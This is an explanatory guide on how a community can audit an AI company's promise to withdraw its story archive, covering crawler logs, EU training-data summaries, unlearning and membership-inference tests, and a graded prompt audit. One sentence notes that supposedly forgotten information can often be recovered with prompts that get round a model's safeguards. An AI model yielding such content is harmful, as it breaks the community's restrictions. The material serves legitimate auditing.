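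The keepers have a strong objection to that arrangement, because an outside reviewer would have to hear a story that custom forbids outsiders to hear. They could choose someone already entitled to hear it, such as a keeper from another family, though the historian might then doubt the reviewer's independence.

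## Checking whether the withdrawal took effect

Six months after the community sent its letter, the company replies that it has done everything it agreed to do. The council can't confirm this with a single test, because the company could keep one promise and break another.

| Promise | Best evidence | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the archive | A search of the next training set | Whether the current model still carries the archive's influence |
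| Remove it from the current model | Comparison with a model retrained without it | Whether the assistant can retell the stories from other sources |
| Change the assistant's conduct | Several hundred answers, graded by community members | Whether the company still trains on the archive |

### Crawler logs and training sets

The association can start by checking the archive's server logs. Because some crawlers use false names, it should compare each visitor's IP address with the addresses the developer publishes for its crawler. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) links to such a list for its crawler, GPTBot. If a visitor from a listed address fetched a page that robots.txt closes to that crawler, the developer has probably broken its promise.

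A log with no crawler visits is weak evidence that the company doesn't have the archive, because it may have copied the archive years ago or got it from someone else. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so the training data may still include years of older copies of a site that blocked the crawler this year.

The company should also say which version of each dataset it used. If it names a Common Crawl release, the association can look up the archive's address in the index for that release. If it says only "Common Crawl" without a date, the association won't know which index to search.

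The most direct check is to search the training set. The company won't publish its data, but an outside auditor could run the search confidentially and report how many pages match the archive. The auditor should also search for a few pages known to be in the set, to confirm that the search works. The result still depends on the company handing over the dataset it actually used.

### The EU's public summaries

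Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of each new general-purpose model they release in the EU. They have until August 2027 to do this for older models. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer must give:

- the amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens;
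- the name of every public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type;
- the names of its crawlers and the period in which they collected data;
- the top 10 per cent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer).

The archive might well appear on the list of domains. If the company's crawler collected 15 trillion tokens from 30 million domains, the average domain supplied 500,000 tokens and the archive supplied 30 times that. But the list covers only what the company or its contractors scraped. If the archive came through Common Crawl, the company can name only Common Crawl. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was also unclear whether to count the top 10 per cent separately for each type of content. An archive of recordings could rank high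 among audio sources but low overall.

Developers have disclosed less than the template requires. The template calls for domain names, but OpenAI gives categories such as "region-specific portals", and it doesn't say which Common Crawl releases it used. By August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No developer had named the websites it crawled.

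Some developers have done better with the same template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a summary for the Polish model Bielik that uses an optional field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. With a line like that, the archive community would at least know that its language was in the data.

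Even a complete summary couldn't show whether one story was in the training set, because developers don't have to list individual works. They also don't have to list text that an assistant fetches while answering. The EU's AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but not whether the developer used a particular work. In a copyright dispute, the rightsholder still has to prove that the work was used, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out.

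The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain that isn't on the list. Answering is voluntary, but the association should ask anyway, because it can hold the company to a written answer. The association can also complain to the AI Office, which can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could easily check a complaint that a developer listed no domain names.

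### Testing for removal

The proper test of removal compares the model with one retrained without the archive. An engineer gives both models the same texts and questions and checks whether they differ more than a pair of separately retrained models would.

Outsiders rarely have a model retrained without the withdrawn data. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that retraining requires access to all the remaining data. For this assistant, it would also take about six million chip-hours. If the company had already retrained the model, it could simply release the new version.

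The company could test its removal method on small models. It could train one with part of the archive and one without, apply the method to the first, and compare the two. Training each model, with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, would take about 83 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. The comparison would show whether the method works on a small model, but not whether the company applied it properly to the assistant.

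### Guessing what a model trained on

Without a retrained model, researchers can try *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's responses whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts each token in the text. If the model predicts an elder's story much better than similar stories, that story may have been in the training data.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tests as an *AUC*, the chance that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A more useful figure for an accusation against a company is how many training texts the test identifies while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports both figures.

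Many published scores are misleading because the two groups of texts differ in more than whether the model trained on them. If the training texts are older than the others, a test can score well by recognising their age. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) warns that such differences can raise the AUC even when a model has memorised little or nothing. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a test on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, reached an AUC of 0.938, but a classifier that used only the sound of the recordings, without using the model, reached 0.998.

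*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoided this problem by using saved copies of the open Pythia models from partway through training. It compared texts the models had already trained on with texts from the same dataset that they hadn't yet reached. No test did significantly better than guessing on any of the models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. This doesn't rule out success on particular kinds of text, and an archive in a rare language may be easier to detect than an average web page.

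Researchers can't correct for a bad comparison by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect differs between tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) ran the same tests on matched and mismatched texts. The largest change in each test's AUC ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, mismatched texts raised one test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

*Dataset inference* tests a whole archive by combining weak evidence from many texts. A test with an AUC of only 0.52 is useless on one story, but with about 3,100 texts from the archive and 3,100 comparable texts from outside the training set, it would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) cites a well-known version of this method by Maini, Jia and colleagues, but it also cites a position paper called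 *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*.

Comparable texts are hard to find. Stories recorded last year, for example, will have younger speakers and newer spellings. Adding up thousands of texts magnifies that small difference as much as it magnifies a trace of training, so the association could accuse a company that had done nothing wrong.

The association can avoid this with material it hasn't published yet. It could toss a coin for each new everyday conversation, publishing the transcript if the coin lands heads and keeping it offline otherwise. The two groups would differ only by chance. If a later model predicts the published transcripts clearly better than the unpublished ones, somebody probably trained it on them. The association can't do this for stories that have been online since 2009.

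### What silence proves

If the council asks the assistant for a story and gets no answer, the story may still be in the model. A filter may have blocked the answer, or the council may have asked in the wrong way. Staufer notes that small changes of style, or translation into another language, can affect what a model reveals. People can also often recover supposedly forgotten information with prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

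Nor does silence prove that the company never trained on the story, since models retain nothing specific from most pages.

Staufer's test is a better way to check for knowledge than waiting for it to appear in a model's output. It compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement about a person, such as her occupation, with the probabilities it assigns to the same sentence with wrong answers, and repeats this in several wordings. Across 200 people and 15 models, larger models had learned more facts, and models had learned more about people with a greater presence on the web. The association could use the test to compare the real hero of an unrestricted story with 99 invented ones. This could reveal knowledge that a refusal hides, if the company allows access to the model's probabilities, but it wouldn't show where the knowledge came from.

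### An audit of the assistant's conduct

Conduct is easier to check than removal, because anyone with an account can see what the assistant does. The archive community could use three groups of prompts:

| Prompts | Example | Who writes and grades them | Number | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating elders | A request for a speech in which an elder welcomes a mine | Members appointed by the council, including elders | 280 | Words attributed to an elder |
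| Restricted stories | A question that gives only a story's title | The keepers | 300 | Any restricted event |
| Harmless questions | Why did the community leave the valley in 1890? | Teachers, a member abroad and an outside historian | 280 | A refusal or an evasive answer |

The harmless questions show whether an assistant is refusing everything. Some should be close to the forbidden requests, such as asking for help with a eulogy for a grandmother or with an invented elder in a play. Others should be about the councils' punishments, and no council member should grade the answers to those.

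The reviewers need answers from the old version of the model before the company changes it, or they will have nothing to compare the new version with. They then mix the old and new answers and remove the labels showing which version produced each one. Two people grade each answer separately under a written rule, and a third settles disagreements.

**How many prompts.** Suppose the old version imitates elders in 10 per cent of its answers and the company says the new one does so in 4 per cent. The reviewers want at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change when there wasn't one (the significance level), and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

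n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With 0.10 and 0.04, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0036, or about 280. The reviewers would expect around 28 failures from the old version and 11 from the new one. With only 60 prompts per version, they would have about a one in four chance of detecting the same fall. To detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, they would need about 2,300.

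The same 280 harmless questions can detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 4 to 10 per cent.

For restricted stories, the keepers want no failures, so they need to test only the new version. But even if it gives 300 clean answers in a row, its true failure rate could still be nearly 1 per cent, because a version that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of doing that (0.99³⁰⁰).

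These figures assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Running 30 prompts ten times each also produces 300 answers, but if answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 55 independent answers. The reviewers should write many different prompts, including some in the community's own language and some that describe an elder without using the word. The failure rate will probably be higher on deliberately difficult prompts than among ordinary users, so the two sides should agree beforehand on which rate they are measuring.

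The company can read anything typed into an assistant it runs, so the keepers should ask about stories without revealing their plots. The company should also agree to delete the test conversations and never train on them.

### What teachers in Hawai'i caught

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked teachers what tools would help them check AI outputs about Hawaiian culture. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there already use AI to plan lessons. In March 2025 the researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, one of which teaches a programme in Hawaiian.

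The researchers showed the teachers real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini: a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a chat with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures that included a Hawaiian classroom. The teachers then sketched tools for finding problems.

They identified five kinds of misrepresentation:

- *Wrong facts.* ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Maui.
- *Shallow references.* Pineapples kept appearing, though many teachers found them offensive because of the plantations' part in colonisation.
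- *Western accounts of history.* One teacher asked where Queen Lili'uokalani's perspective was.
- *Too little diversity.* The pictured classroom seemed to contain only Polynesian children.
- *A culture stuck in the past.* A picture of a traditional fishing method first came out as an old-fashioned line drawing.

An engineer testing for insults would probably have missed most of these. But the teachers didn't always agree. Some saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle, and others had never heard of the carved bamboo stamp in one of the pictures, so they couldn't tell the picture was wrong. Traditional stories also vary with the teller. One group therefore wanted a tool that showed who had written a source and who had taught that person, because they couldn't judge from a citation alone whether to trust the source.

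The workshop groups also disagreed about who should run such a tool. One wanted state education officials to run it, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. Zhao and colleagues had planned a general auditing tool, but concluded that it could oversimplify the knowledge it was meant to protect. They suggest letting less experienced reviewers flag answers and pass them to people with more cultural knowledge.

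The teachers were volunteers from one island, and nobody has yet tested their designs in a classroom. So the study is good evidence of what local reviewers notice, but not of how often AI systems make these mistakes or whether the tools would reduce them. It also supports choosing reviewers for the archive audit by what they know and recording their disagreements, since a disputed answer may mean that the rule is unclear.

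### When the results go out of date

An audit covers only the version that the reviewers tested. The company may later change the weights, shorten the standing instructions or replace the filter, perhaps without changing the name users see. Any of these changes can bring the imitations back. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra summary applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a community can't count on a new summary being published when a model changes.

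Between full audits, a monthly check of 60 prompts would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure if the failure rate had risen to 5 per cent. However, over 14 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, the reviewers would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed, so they should repeat a failed test with new prompts before demanding a penalty.

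Even if the company's own assistant passes every test, another business could build a "talk to an elder" app on the same model without the company's instruction or filter. It could also train the model further on recordings copied from the archive. Under the EU rules, a business that changes a model enough to become its legal provider only has to summarise the data it added. The community should test the most popular products built on the model, and the company should require its customers to keep the protections.

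**Reviewers' time.** The first audit produces 1,420 answers: 280 to imitation prompts and 280 to harmless questions for each of two versions, plus the keepers' 300. If two people spend two minutes each on every answer, grading takes about 95 hours. Retesting only the new version takes about 57 hours, so four releases a year would take nearly 230. At $40 an hour, the rate implied by the gift cards in Hawai'i, that would cost about $9,200 a year, not counting the time spent writing prompts.

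The company can afford the checking much more easily than the community. Zhao and colleagues warn against letting the work fall disproportionately on marginalised people, and note that reviewers may never benefit from it if the developer alone decides what to fix. The company should pay in advance into a fund that the association controls, so that nobody's pay depends on a good result.

### Terms for the agreement

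The community should settle these terms before the first test, while the company still wants its cooperation:

1. **Records.** For each new model, the company names the dataset versions it used and lets an outside auditor search the training set for the archive.
2. **Claims of removal.** The company says which method it used and shares its comparison with a retrained model, or states plainly that it has none.
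3. **Access.** Reviewers can test the app, and also the model without its filter. The company deletes their conversations afterwards.
4. **Notice.** The company gives 30 days' warning of a new release or a change to the relevant instructions or filters, and keeps the old version available until the reviewers have finished.
5. **Retesting.** The reviewers repeat the audit at each release, with at least half of the prompts new. They run the short check every month.
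6. **Pass marks.** Both sides agree on the highest acceptable failure rate for each group of prompts, including wrongful refusals.
7. **Consequences.** If a second test confirms a failure, the company fixes it within 14 days or switches off the feature concerned. It blocks a leaked restricted story the same day.
8. **Other businesses.** Customers who build on the model must keep the protections, and the company investigates any product the community reports.
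9. **Pay and publication.** The company pays for reviewers' time, and the community may publish the scores without the company's approval.
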